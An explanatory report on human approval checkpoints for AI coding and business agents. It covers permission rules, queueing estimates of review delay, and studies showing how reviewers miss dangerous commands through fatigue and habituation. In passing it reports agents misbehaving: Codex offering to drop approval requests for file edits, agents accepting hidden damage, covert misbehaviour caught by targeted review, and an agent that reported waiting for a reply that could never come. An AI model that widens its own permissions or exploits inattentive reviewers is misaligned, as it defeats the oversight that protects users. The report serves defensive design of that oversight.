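Tencent's CodeBuddy sets checkpoints by type of action. By default, it needs approval to edit files, run shell commands or send requests to websites. For outside tools connected through MCP, the user sets rules to allow, ask or deny, and a newly connected server must pass a trust check on first use. Anthropic's documentation shows that Claude Code, like CodeBuddy, lets approval for a command last longer than approval for a file edit. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, the permission applies to all later sessions in that project.

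CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain language. IMDA reproduces a database backup command that few people outside engineering could read. CodeBuddy explains that the command will make a compressed copy, where it will save the copy, and that the original database will not change. This lets a reviewer who can't read the code judge the described effects. But if the same model writes the command and the explanation, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

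Lasting approvals are also risky because a later command can resemble an approved one and do more. In IMDA's example, a developer has allowed a command that fetches a documentation page, and a later version also writes a file. IMDA reports that CodeBuddy can require fresh approval for such a command, even though the developer has allowed the pattern. CodeBuddy's *Permission Rules* gives a somewhat different order of checks, in which prohibitions come first, then trusted permissions, then the safety check for risky commands, and a trusted permission can bypass that check. The two accounts may refer to different versions or kinds of permission, so a company that relies on this protection should test it with a command it has already allowed.

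By default, CodeBuddy is closest to "agent and human collaborate", since edits and commands are significant steps. As users grant more lasting approvals, it moves towards "agent operates, human approves", possibly without anyone having decided to change the level.

X0PA, which sells recruitment software, places approval checkpoints at two stages of hiring. Its agents assess and rank candidates, and recruiters and hiring managers approve the shortlist and the final selection. They see matching scores and the reasons for the ranking, and can override a recommendation. X0PA also trains them to expect certain errors, such as an agent misreading an unusual career path. The closest level is "agent operates, human approves", because the agents work between the two checkpoints without asking for approval.

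A recruiter who approves a shortlist also rejects applicants they have not considered. If the agents rank 500 applicants and the recruiter reviews only the top 20, approving the list rejects the other 480. An applicant with an unusual career is likely to be among them, so training the recruiter to spot careers the agents have misread helps only if the recruiter also looks further down the ranking. A company could add a random sample of rejected applicants to each approval request.

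Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private bank, also has staff review its system's work in stages. The system drafts memos on the source of clients' wealth, but only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Staff check its work after it has assessed the income and financial documents, then approve the finished memo. The early check is valuable because a wrong dividend figure could otherwise affect every later calculation and end up in a well-written memo, where it would be harder to notice. The system's steps most closely match "agent operates, human approves".

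### How checkpoints fail

User review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 80 of them, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching off all approval requests. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Six reports involved both problems.

In the first group, the checkpoint existed in the software but no longer stopped anything. Zhong and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of approval requests, which can reach hundreds in one session. The second group is more troubling because even a careful reviewer can miss the danger. For example, a command that builds a program may run a malicious component, written by somebody else, that reads the user's secret keys, while the reviewer sees only an ordinary build command.

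Even a simple task can lead an agent to make a bad approval request. When Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in one file, it proposed a long command with several checks attached. It also offered to stop asking for approval of the part that edits files. Accepting that offer would have let it make the same kind of edit to other files without approval.

The study cannot show how often checkpoints fail, because most of the reports came from GitHub, where developers post about faults and few would post about a request they had sensibly refused. Reviewers also contributed to fewer reports than the technology did. The model contributed to 168 reports and the software that runs it to 218. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the cases involved files or secrets that the user could not fully recover.

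Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user sees which files the agent created, changed or deleted, then accepts or discards the changes. Reading a secret cannot be undone, so YoloFS names the protected file and prompts the user for approval before the agent opens it. If the user doesn't respond in time, YoloFS denies access.

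In a test on 11 small projects where a routine command caused hidden damage, Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the task. In one of these, a script copied a program to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. The changes were still provisional, so a user could have rejected them, but no real users took part, and some might have agreed with the agent. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 answers per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it.

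This approach works well for files because a computer can keep two versions of them. It does not help with a bank transfer, which has no provisional version unless the bank offers one.

### Approving a plan or each action

A company can also reduce the number of requests by having a person approve the agent's plan before the work starts. A plan shows what the actions are for and how they fit together. The clerk might notice that the agent intends to pay two invoices for the same delivery, which would not be clear from either payment request alone. A plan is also easy to correct because nothing has happened yet.

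But the agent may write the plan before it has read the invoice. The plan "Pay the supplier the amount due" reads the same whether or not a fraudster has changed the account number on the invoice, and the wrong number appears only when the agent prepares the transfer. IMDA also lists drifting from an earlier plan among the ways agents go wrong, so approving a plan gives little assurance unless software checks the agent's later actions against it.

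When an agent requests approval for one action at a time, the clerk sees the exact amount and account but may not see why the agent wants to pay. Each of thirty $4,900 payments to one new supplier could look reasonable on its own, even though a plan listing all thirty would look very strange.

In two of IMDA's case studies, software enforces a plan that a person has approved. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow, so the director approves each run once instead of approving every salary. If two employees' salaries went to each other's accounts, the total would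 be unchanged, so the payroll process also has to check account details.

Ant International, a payments company, is trialling a tool that drafts a step-by-step procedure from an employee's description of a task in ordinary language. Once the employee approves the procedure, the tool turns it into code that can run repeatedly. One example procedure checks file names, file locations and the addresses a computer contacts for signs that an attacker has taken control of it. Code is less likely to depart from the plan than a model that decides each step anew. But one approval covers every future run, so if the employee overlooks a missing step, every run will omit it.

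For the invoice agent, a combination seems best. After the agent has read the invoices, the clerk approves a list of the payments in the batch, with amounts and accounts. The software then releases payments that match the list exactly and holds any that differ. This gives the clerk the overview of a plan and the details of the individual payments, though checking 200 accounts on one screen still takes effort.

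### What is left for the observer

A literal reading of IMDA's list of irreversible actions suggests that every payment and every outgoing message needs approval. An agent at the highest level, "agent operates, human observes", could then do little more than sort files and draft reports. A company can exempt small payments by setting a limit, but it can't use an amount to separate a meeting reminder from an admission of liability, which are both communications.

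Some of IMDA's case studies don't fit that reading. Workday's human resources agents can send reminders to interviewers and candidates, and IMDA doesn't mention anyone approving each reminder. Stability Solutions' agent Howard replies to strangers, and employees check only the incoming messages. If a customer service agent needed approval for every reply, it would only be drafting replies for employees to send. Treating IMDA's examples as strict rules will lead a company to require too many approvals, but ignoring them could let an agent make promises in the company's name.

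Companies can make some messages safe enough for the top level. One way is to hold each email for ten minutes before sending it so that an observer can cancel it, though this helps only if somebody is watching. Another is to approve the wording once. The invoice agent could then send a standard payment confirmation without asking, with the amount copied from the ledger, while the software holds any message that departs from the template. The software only has to check that an email matches an approved text, which is much easier than judging whether it admits liability.

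## Waiting time for human review

When a checkpoint holds an action, the work stops until a person answers. The time from the agent's request to the answer is the review latency. It consists of waiting time, which lasts until a reviewer opens the request, and reading time, which lasts from then until the decision. Only reading time adds control, because that is when the reviewer checks the action, for example by comparing the account number with the order. But all the other requests wait while the reviewer reads one, so careful reading makes the queue longer.

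### A queue of approval requests

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing legal and company rules while an agent runs, estimates the wait with a standard formula from queueing theory:

expected wait = P ÷ (c × μ − λ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | Arrival rate: how many requests reach the reviewers per hour |
| μ | Review rate: how many requests one reviewer can answer per hour |
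| c | Number of reviewers |
| P | Probability that a new request finds every reviewer busy and has to wait |

Together, the reviewers can answer at most c × μ requests an hour, so the formula divides by their spare capacity. P depends on the number of reviewers and on their utilisation, ρ = λ ÷ (c × μ), which is the share of their time spent on requests. With a single reviewer, P equals ρ, because a new request waits exactly when that reviewer is busy.

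Suppose one reviewer needs two minutes per request on average and can therefore answer 30 an hour.

| Requests per hour | Utilisation | Calculation (hours) | Average wait | Average latency, with reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 0.5 ÷ 15 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 0.9 ÷ 3 | 18 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 0.967 ÷ 1 | 58 minutes | 60 minutes |

Going from 27 to 29 requests an hour adds only four minutes of work per hour but more than triples the wait, because spare capacity falls from three requests an hour to one. A manager may overlook this and think that a reviewer who is busy 90 per cent of the time has room for a little more work.

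Now suppose that reading a request properly takes four minutes. The reviewer can then answer only 15 an hour, so the 15 requests an hour that used to wait two minutes each now overload the queue. At this rate, one reviewer can't provide both short waits and careful reading, which is the central trade-off between speed and meaningful control. A second careful reviewer would bring the average wait down to 80 seconds, but the company would have to pay another salary.

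When requests arrive as fast as reviewers can answer them, or faster, the formula does not apply because the queue keeps growing. A simpler calculation that tracks the backlog then works better. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents* (2026), a simulation of mixed teams of people and agents, adds each period's new escalations to the backlog and subtracts those that people resolve. If 18 requests an hour reach a reviewer who can answer 15, an eight-hour day ends with 24 unanswered. After five days the backlog is 120, which is a full day's work for the reviewer.

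When Dayos sorted its IT tickets, it considered whether a person could realistically review each step. The formula makes it possible to calculate this. At the "collaborate" level, the invoice agent makes 400 requests over an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. A clerk who takes two minutes over each request can answer 30 an hour, so the level is not feasible with one clerk. It is feasible with two, with an average wait of about four and a half minutes.

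### Where the model fails

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). It also assumes that reading times follow an exponential distribution, with many short readings and a few long ones, and that the reviewers are always on duty.

Agents easily break the first assumption. Suppose the invoice agent prepares ten large payments overnight and sends all ten requests at 9 a.m. The formula gives an average wait of one minute for a rate of ten requests an hour. But the first request doesn't wait, the second waits two minutes and the last waits 18, so the average is nine minutes. The clerk's absence can lengthen waits even more. A request sent at 6 p.m. to a clerk who starts work at 9 a.m. waits 15 hours, however small the load.

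Reading times can also vary more or less than the formula assumes. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula that accounts for this variation. For the reviewer with 27 requests an hour, it gives a wait of 9 minutes instead of 18 if every request takes exactly two minutes. But if 95 per cent of requests take 30 seconds and the rest take half an hour, the wait rises to roughly an hour and a half, although the average reading time is still about two minutes. A queue that mixes small payments with long contracts could look like this, which is a good reason to send the contracts to a different reviewer.

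The most important assumption for control is that reviewers read at the same pace however long the queue is. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a sensible reviewer would not. In their model, the reviewer checks a piece of AI work only if the chance of an error seems to exceed a threshold. The threshold is higher when delaying other tasks does more harm, and lower when errors do more harm or checking is better at finding them. In one worked example, the threshold rises from about 11 to 33 per cent as risky work becomes more common and the queue gets longer, so the reviewer lets more doubtful work through just when there is more of it.

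This result is theoretical, but some evidence shows the same pattern. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, cites research on patent examiners who had less time for each application because they were promoted. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. If a clerk responds to a long queue in the same way, waits stay short, and a manager who monitors only waiting times will see nothing wrong.

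### The reversibility window

How long a review can take depends on the action. Besanson compares the wait with the reversibility window, the time within which a company can undo an action before the cost of doing so grows. Suppose a bank allows a company to recall a transfer for 30 minutes. If an agent pays first and a clerk reviews the payment afterwards, a wait of 18 minutes leaves enough time to read the request and recall the money. After a wait of 58 minutes, the clerk can still review the payment but can only report the loss.

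If the agent holds the payment until the clerk approves it, there is nothing to undo yet. The payment can then wait until the delay itself does harm, for example because a discount for early payment expires. Besanson uses one number for both this wait and the time available to undo an action. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software refuses it if nobody answers. Since the order hasn't been placed yet, the 600 seconds limit the wait and have little to do with how long the company would have to cancel the order. It is better to set the two times separately, because an invoice that can safely wait two weeks may lead to a transfer that the bank will recall for only half an hour.

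Comparing the window with the average wait is also too lenient. If reading takes two minutes on average and 22 requests arrive an hour, one reviewer's average wait is 5.5 minutes, well within the 600-second window. But under the model's assumptions, about 26 per cent of requests would wait more than ten minutes for an answer. To keep late answers to 5 per cent, the reviewer could accept only 12 requests an hour, 40 per cent of capacity. If careful reading takes four minutes on average, 8 per cent of answers would be late even without a queue.

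Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe from their own experience a system for checking the identity of credit applicants in which delay did have a drawback. The agents looked up the lender's policies in a document store, and a policy change did not affect their decisions until a person had approved the new version. The lender accepted this lag in exchange for control. But an outdated policy in the same store had once made the agents demand checks from customers who no longer needed them.

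The time for review may also run out before anyone knows there is something to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a median gap of two-thirds of the run. Restoring the agents' own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. An AI model classified the runs, and the tasks were mostly research questions from benchmarks, so the proportions may be different in office work. But if an agent asks for help only once something looks wrong, the action that needs reversing may have happened much earlier.

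### Why the average case time misleads

Most companies send only some cases to a person, so the delay falls on those cases alone. Guda and colleagues give a formula for the average, which simplifies to:

average case time = automated time + reviewed share × review wait

Waiting time here includes the time the reviewer spends reading the case. If the automated work takes 1 minute, 10 per cent of cases go to a person and the waiting time for each review is 4 hours, the average time per case is 1 + 0.1 × 240 = 25 minutes. But nine in ten cases take 1 minute and the rest take just over 4 hours, so a company would mislead its customers by promising an answer in about 25 minutes.

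Waiting times for the identity checks had the same two peaks. Before the lender used agents, a case typically took two to three days. Afterwards, about four in five finished the same day, and the rest went to human reviewers and finished within a week. Even if every reviewed case took the full week, these cases would add only 1.4 days to the average, so the average wait may well have fallen. But some applicants with unusual or doubtful cases, which were the ones sent to reviewers, may have waited more than twice as long as before.

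When cases queue for a reviewer, sending fewer of them to review reduces both the number of slow cases and the time each one takes. Guda and colleagues find only the first effect because they treat the review wait as fixed. Suppose an agent handles 270 cases an hour and sends 10 per cent to one reviewer, who takes two minutes over each. The reviewer then receives 27 requests an hour, and the average latency is 20 minutes. If the agent sends only 5 per cent, the latency falls to under four minutes, and the delay from review, averaged over all cases, falls from two minutes to 11 seconds.

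For the same reason, growth can overwhelm a review team even if the reviewed share never changes. If one case in five is referred, a lender with 100 cases a day has 20 to review, and with 1,000 cases it has 200. Guda and colleagues report that their review queue grew with the referral rate of one in five "rather than with total volume", but at a constant rate, the number of referred cases grows with total volume.

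### When faster tasks lengthen the queue

The main result of *Queue & AI* is that AI can save time on the average task and still make tasks wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does everything by hand, at one hour per task, with a team that only reviews AI drafts. Each review takes half an hour, but in 15 per cent of cases the reviewer misses an error, which later takes over two hours on average to correct. The average task therefore needs 0.85 hours of human time, less than the hour it takes by hand. But the times vary much more with AI, and an occasional long correction delays every task queued behind it.

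Waits are longer with AI than without it when fewer than about 0.76 new tasks arrive an hour. Above that rate, AI shortens the waits because the manual team is so close to overload that the saving in average time matters more than the unevenness. Using AI for only some tasks doesn't help in this model. If AI lengthens the waits, using it for fewer tasks always shortens them, and they are shortest with no AI.

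The effect in this example is small. With 0.6 tasks an hour, the average wait rises from about 50 minutes by hand to 60 with AI, but the task itself takes nine minutes less. The total time from arrival to completion is therefore almost the same, about 110 minutes by hand and 111 with AI. The difference would be larger if errors took longer to correct. The figures are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo leave measuring them in real organisations to future work.

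A company with an approval queue can measure review time more usefully by including the time later spent fixing missed errors. Suppose a clerk reads each payment for two minutes and misses an error in one of every 50, and each missed error takes three hours to fix. Each payment takes 5.6 minutes on average. If the clerk reads for four minutes and misses an error in only one of every 200, the average falls to 4.9 minutes. Careful reading would be quicker overall, although it would look slower in a report on approvals per hour.

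How much review an agent needs also depends on how well its confidence matches its accuracy. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as checking whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and cases below a chosen threshold counted as going to human review. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To meet a reliability target of 76 per cent, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

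In a busy queue, that difference could determine whether review is workable. Suppose each system handles 75 cases an hour and a single reviewer needs two minutes per case, which is very fast for a medical audit. Sonnet 5 would send the reviewer about 22 cases an hour, with an average wait of about 6 minutes. GPT-5.4 would send 29.4 an hour, and the average wait would be 98 minutes.

No clinicians took part in the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that human reviewers would get 90 per cent of cases right, but a reviewer with a 98-minute queue might do worse. They calculated that, to meet the target, reviewers would have to get at least 80.5 per cent right for GPT-5.4 but only 67.7 per cent for Sonnet 5. The review shares are somewhat erratic because some systems output their confidence in very coarse steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different values, and the only threshold that met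 the target sent every case to review.

### Shortening the wait

The table starts with one reviewer who reads for two minutes and receives 29 requests an hour, which wait 58 minutes on average.

| Change | Average wait | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the requests | 1.9 minutes | Possibly more actions without review |
| Add a second reviewer | 37 seconds | Another salary |
| Slow the agents to 20 requests an hour | 4 minutes | About a third less work done |
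| Approve one list an hour, at a minute per request | About 44 minutes | Less attention to each request |
| Read for one minute instead of two | 56 seconds | Less attention to each request |

Sending fewer requests is the easiest way to reduce waiting time, if the company can do it without giving up protection. Besanson suggests telling the agent the company's rules in advance, so that it plans fewer actions that need approval. The software still enforces the rules, so a mistake by the agent wastes time but does not reduce safety. Raising the payment limit also shortens the queue, but it lets more payments through without review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15 per cent more covert misbehaviour by agents than spreading human attention over everything, at the same rate of false alarms. This was a single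 comparison, but it suggests that more review does not always improve detection.

Besanson also proposes to "tighten" the escalation rule when waits are too long, so that the agent asks earlier and the reviewer has more time before the action is due. But a tighter rule also sends more requests, as Besanson explains, and these make the waits longer when the queue is already close to overload.

Besanson argues that an overloaded team gains more from halving the requests than from hiring. By the same formula, though, a single reviewer gains more from hiring, since a second person cuts the wait to 37 seconds. The argument is stronger for a large team, because halving the requests to ten reviewers relieves them about as much as hiring ten more.

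Hiring more reviewers may also help only temporarily. Naito shows that if the total time needed to read incoming work grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling review capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. That calculation is for institutions such as patent offices, where anyone can submit as much as they like. A company has more control over how much work its agents produce, so it can hire for a known load. But if an agent answers the public, the company has little more control over the load than a patent office does.

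Grouping approvals reduces the clerk's work more than it reduces the wait. In the table, the hourly list cuts the clerk's reading from 58 minutes an hour to 29, because related payments are quicker to check together. But a request waits half an hour on average before the clerk opens the list. Grouping therefore suits supplier payments that are due next week, but not an action with a ten-minute limit.

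Slowing the agents moves the delay earlier. Invoices wait in the inbox instead of the approval queue, and suppliers may not be paid any sooner. But an invoice that the agent hasn't touched can't leave the ledger half updated, and the clerk isn't tempted to rush approvals to get through a long list of requests.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a fixed limit on how much each reviewer handles in a given period, set separately for each risk tier. When the load exceeds the limit, the company must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is probably the most valuable of the remedies, because it limits the load before reviewers have to choose between reading requests properly and clearing the queue. The report does not propose a number. A company could base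 the limit on how long a careful review takes and leave a good part of each hour free. If each review takes four minutes and reviewers spend 60 per cent of their time on reviews, the limit would be nine requests an hour.

If requests differ much in length, the limit should be in minutes of review time rather than number of requests. Naito proposes a similar limit for patent offices. They would estimate an application's reading time from features that software can count, such as claims and pages, and cap the total reading time they admit. The same method would work for contracts, though a short contract with one unusual clause may need more time than a long standard one.

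Refusing a request when its time limit expires prevents a late answer from becoming an accidental approval, but it doesn't let reviewers handle more requests. If a quarter of requests expire, a quarter of the work doesn't get done, and an agent that tries again adds to the queue that caused the refusal. The software should therefore count repeated requests and stop the agent after a few. A time limit also ends the wait when a request never reaches a reviewer. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent sent a question to the wrong coworker in a simulated company and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

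## Whether human reviewers catch bad actions

An approval step protects a company only if the reviewer refuses bad actions, and the share of them that the reviewer refuses is the catch rate. In the earlier invoice agent calculation, which used made-up figures, one level of human involvement was acceptable if the clerk caught 80 per cent of errors but not if the clerk caught 40 per cent. In a large experiment on real people, the catch rate was much lower than either figure.

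### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace most approval requests in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered the agent's approval requests. Partway through each session, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

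The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the check's for each command, as shown in the following table.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

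Adding human review to the software check would have made little difference, because the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the commands, against 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

The testers' catch rate also fell during a session, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. But the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, which could explain part of the fall. The early rate is arguably more worrying than the fall, because shorter sessions might prevent some fatigue, but even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

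The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A tester who approves the deletion of a disposable test folder may not have overlooked anything, and might be more careful with a year of their own work. But people usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and wanted to make this change. It recorded the answers, so there is no particular reason to doubt the counts, but a different choice of dangerous commands could have produced a smaller gap. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers and the check refused in this experiment. Without that figure the comparison is incomplete, because a check that blocked every command would have a catch rate of 100 per cent.

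Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4 per cent for sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those working on sensitive systems may have preferred manual approval, in which case any mistakes would have been more serious anyway. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

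### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them, although it accepts that most requests are probably safe. Users who read every request would also approve the safe ones, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading.

An approval rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests users catch. Suppose two groups of users each receive 10,000 requests, ten of which are dangerous. The first group refuses nine of the dangerous requests and 291 others that they don't want. The second refuses one dangerous request and 299 others. Both groups approve 97 per cent of requests, but the first catches nine times as many dangerous ones.

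An approval rate is informative only if the share of bad requests is known. If 5 per cent of requests were bad, users who refused only 3 per cent of all requests would miss at least two in five of the bad ones. Nobody has published that share for Claude Code. The approval rate is also an average over very different requests, from running a harmless test to deleting a folder, so a company would learn more by calculating it separately for each risk tier.

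The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39 per cent, suggests that users read some of what Claude Code shows them. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so neither the 39 per cent rate nor the 3 per cent rate measures how often users catch bad actions. A user who argues about a program's design may still overlook a dangerous step in the plan.

### Experiments with more bad actions

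People have done much better in experiments where bad actions were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each action.

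In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them bad. Some saw only a short description of the next action. Others also saw the user's original instructions and how the action followed from earlier steps.

| Experiment | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
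| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, instructions and consequences | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The rarity of bad requests probably explains much of the difference. Reviewers expect more of what they have just seen, so after approving 50 good requests they expect the next to be good. The experiments also differed in other ways. Yan described each action in plain language, while Anthropic's testers had to read commands. The sessions of Hossain and colleagues took only about 20 minutes. The higher figures are best seen as how often people catch bad actions when they are fresh and half expecting trouble.

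The fuller display also raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33 and led volunteers to refuse more good requests. If only one request in 1,000 were bad, reviewers who behaved like this would refuse about 142 good requests for every bad one they reviewed. They would presumably learn to refuse less often, and would then probably catch fewer bad ones too.

Another result from Yan suggests that fewer requests may not restore people's attention. Members of one group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 67 per cent of the time,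 compared with 40 per cent for participants who were asked to approve every action.

Some of this gap arose because "never" rules had already blocked actions for the most cautious people, but that does not explain why the group blocked less overall. People who have written rules may feel already protected, though the experiment did not test this. The comparison was also not fully random, because Yan recruited some of the group later than the others.

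Failing to stop an action in this study was also not always a mistake, since many people would be glad for an assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight. Only four of the 34 people who had to approve each action stopped that call, while 27 stopped the assistant from posting publicly that the user was travelling.

### Missing errors while feeling confident

Reviewers can also try hard and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the automatic tests caught in another two, and had a silent error that the tests missed in the remaining two. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

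Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors with usable results (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they had checked properly would have revealed few of the missed errors.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, so inaction rarely explains why they missed the agent's error. They often ran the supplied example again or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the error. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but did not recognize what it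 meant.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. For a company, this suggests choosing reviewers who could do the work themselves over those who have used the agent most.

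These participants reviewed finished code, so the results apply more directly to checking an agent's work than to approving its next action. The results are also specific to the errors tested. Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, so a different set of tasks could have produced a much higher or lower average.

### Habituation or justified trust

Laboratory sessions are too short to show how months of working with an agent affect a reviewer. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from AI agents. The reviewers wrote a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025.

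| Measure | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth of experience |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on the code per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median delay before the review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Earlier and later reviews |

When Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record into an earlier and a later part, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so. Even in the later part, most reviews did not approve the change.

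The delay runs from the submission of a change to its review, so it includes waiting time, and a longer delay does not necessarily mean that reviewers took more care. Yu and colleagues think reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. This is plausible, since a small increase in load can make a queue much longer, but they did not measure reading time.

They consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents' code was good, were overloaded, or had stopped looking closely out of habit. They favour habit, mainly because comments fell by 22 per cent, and fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more code but inspected it as thoroughly as before.

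Fewer comments are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so someone who reads just as closely but finds fewer faults will also write fewer comments. A reviewer with good reasons to trust an agent also has good reasons to inspect its work less.

In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient about everything, but better code from agents would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues respond that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the date, which is evidence against updates to the agents as the cause. However, developers who have used an agent for months may give it clearer tasks,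 which would improve its later code.

The study cannot settle the matter because it does not measure code quality. Suppose that 10 per cent of an agent's changes contain an error and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these changes, so two bad changes in every 100 get through. If the agent improves until only 2 per cent of its changes contain an error, reviewers could catch just 20 per cent of them and let through 1.6, still fewer than before. If the error rate falls only to 5 per cent, reviewers who catch 20 per cent let through four. Less scrutiny is therefore reasonable when the error rate falls faster than reviewers' attention does, provided that no single error could be disastrous.

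Reviewers are poorly placed to notice their own inattention. They judge an agent partly by the errors they have found, and an inattentive reviewer finds few, so misplaced trust feels justified. Similarly, most of the people who missed silent errors in the Python study felt confident in the code. The GitHub records probably reflect some justified trust and some inattention, and I would not use them alone to conclude that review has failed.

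### Developers who know the risks

Knowing about the dangers does not seem to make people approve more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. Twenty-one per cent often approved reading passwords and other sensitive files this way, and 36 per cent often approved connecting to the internet or outside tools this way.

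Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

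The survey relies on people's own accounts of their habits, and quickly approving a familiar action can be sensible. It also cannot show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness, but it does cast doubt on whether a warning about the risks would be enough. Developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to the code also tended to review several kinds of action more closely. The researchers suggest that inspecting the changes gives developers something concrete to check.

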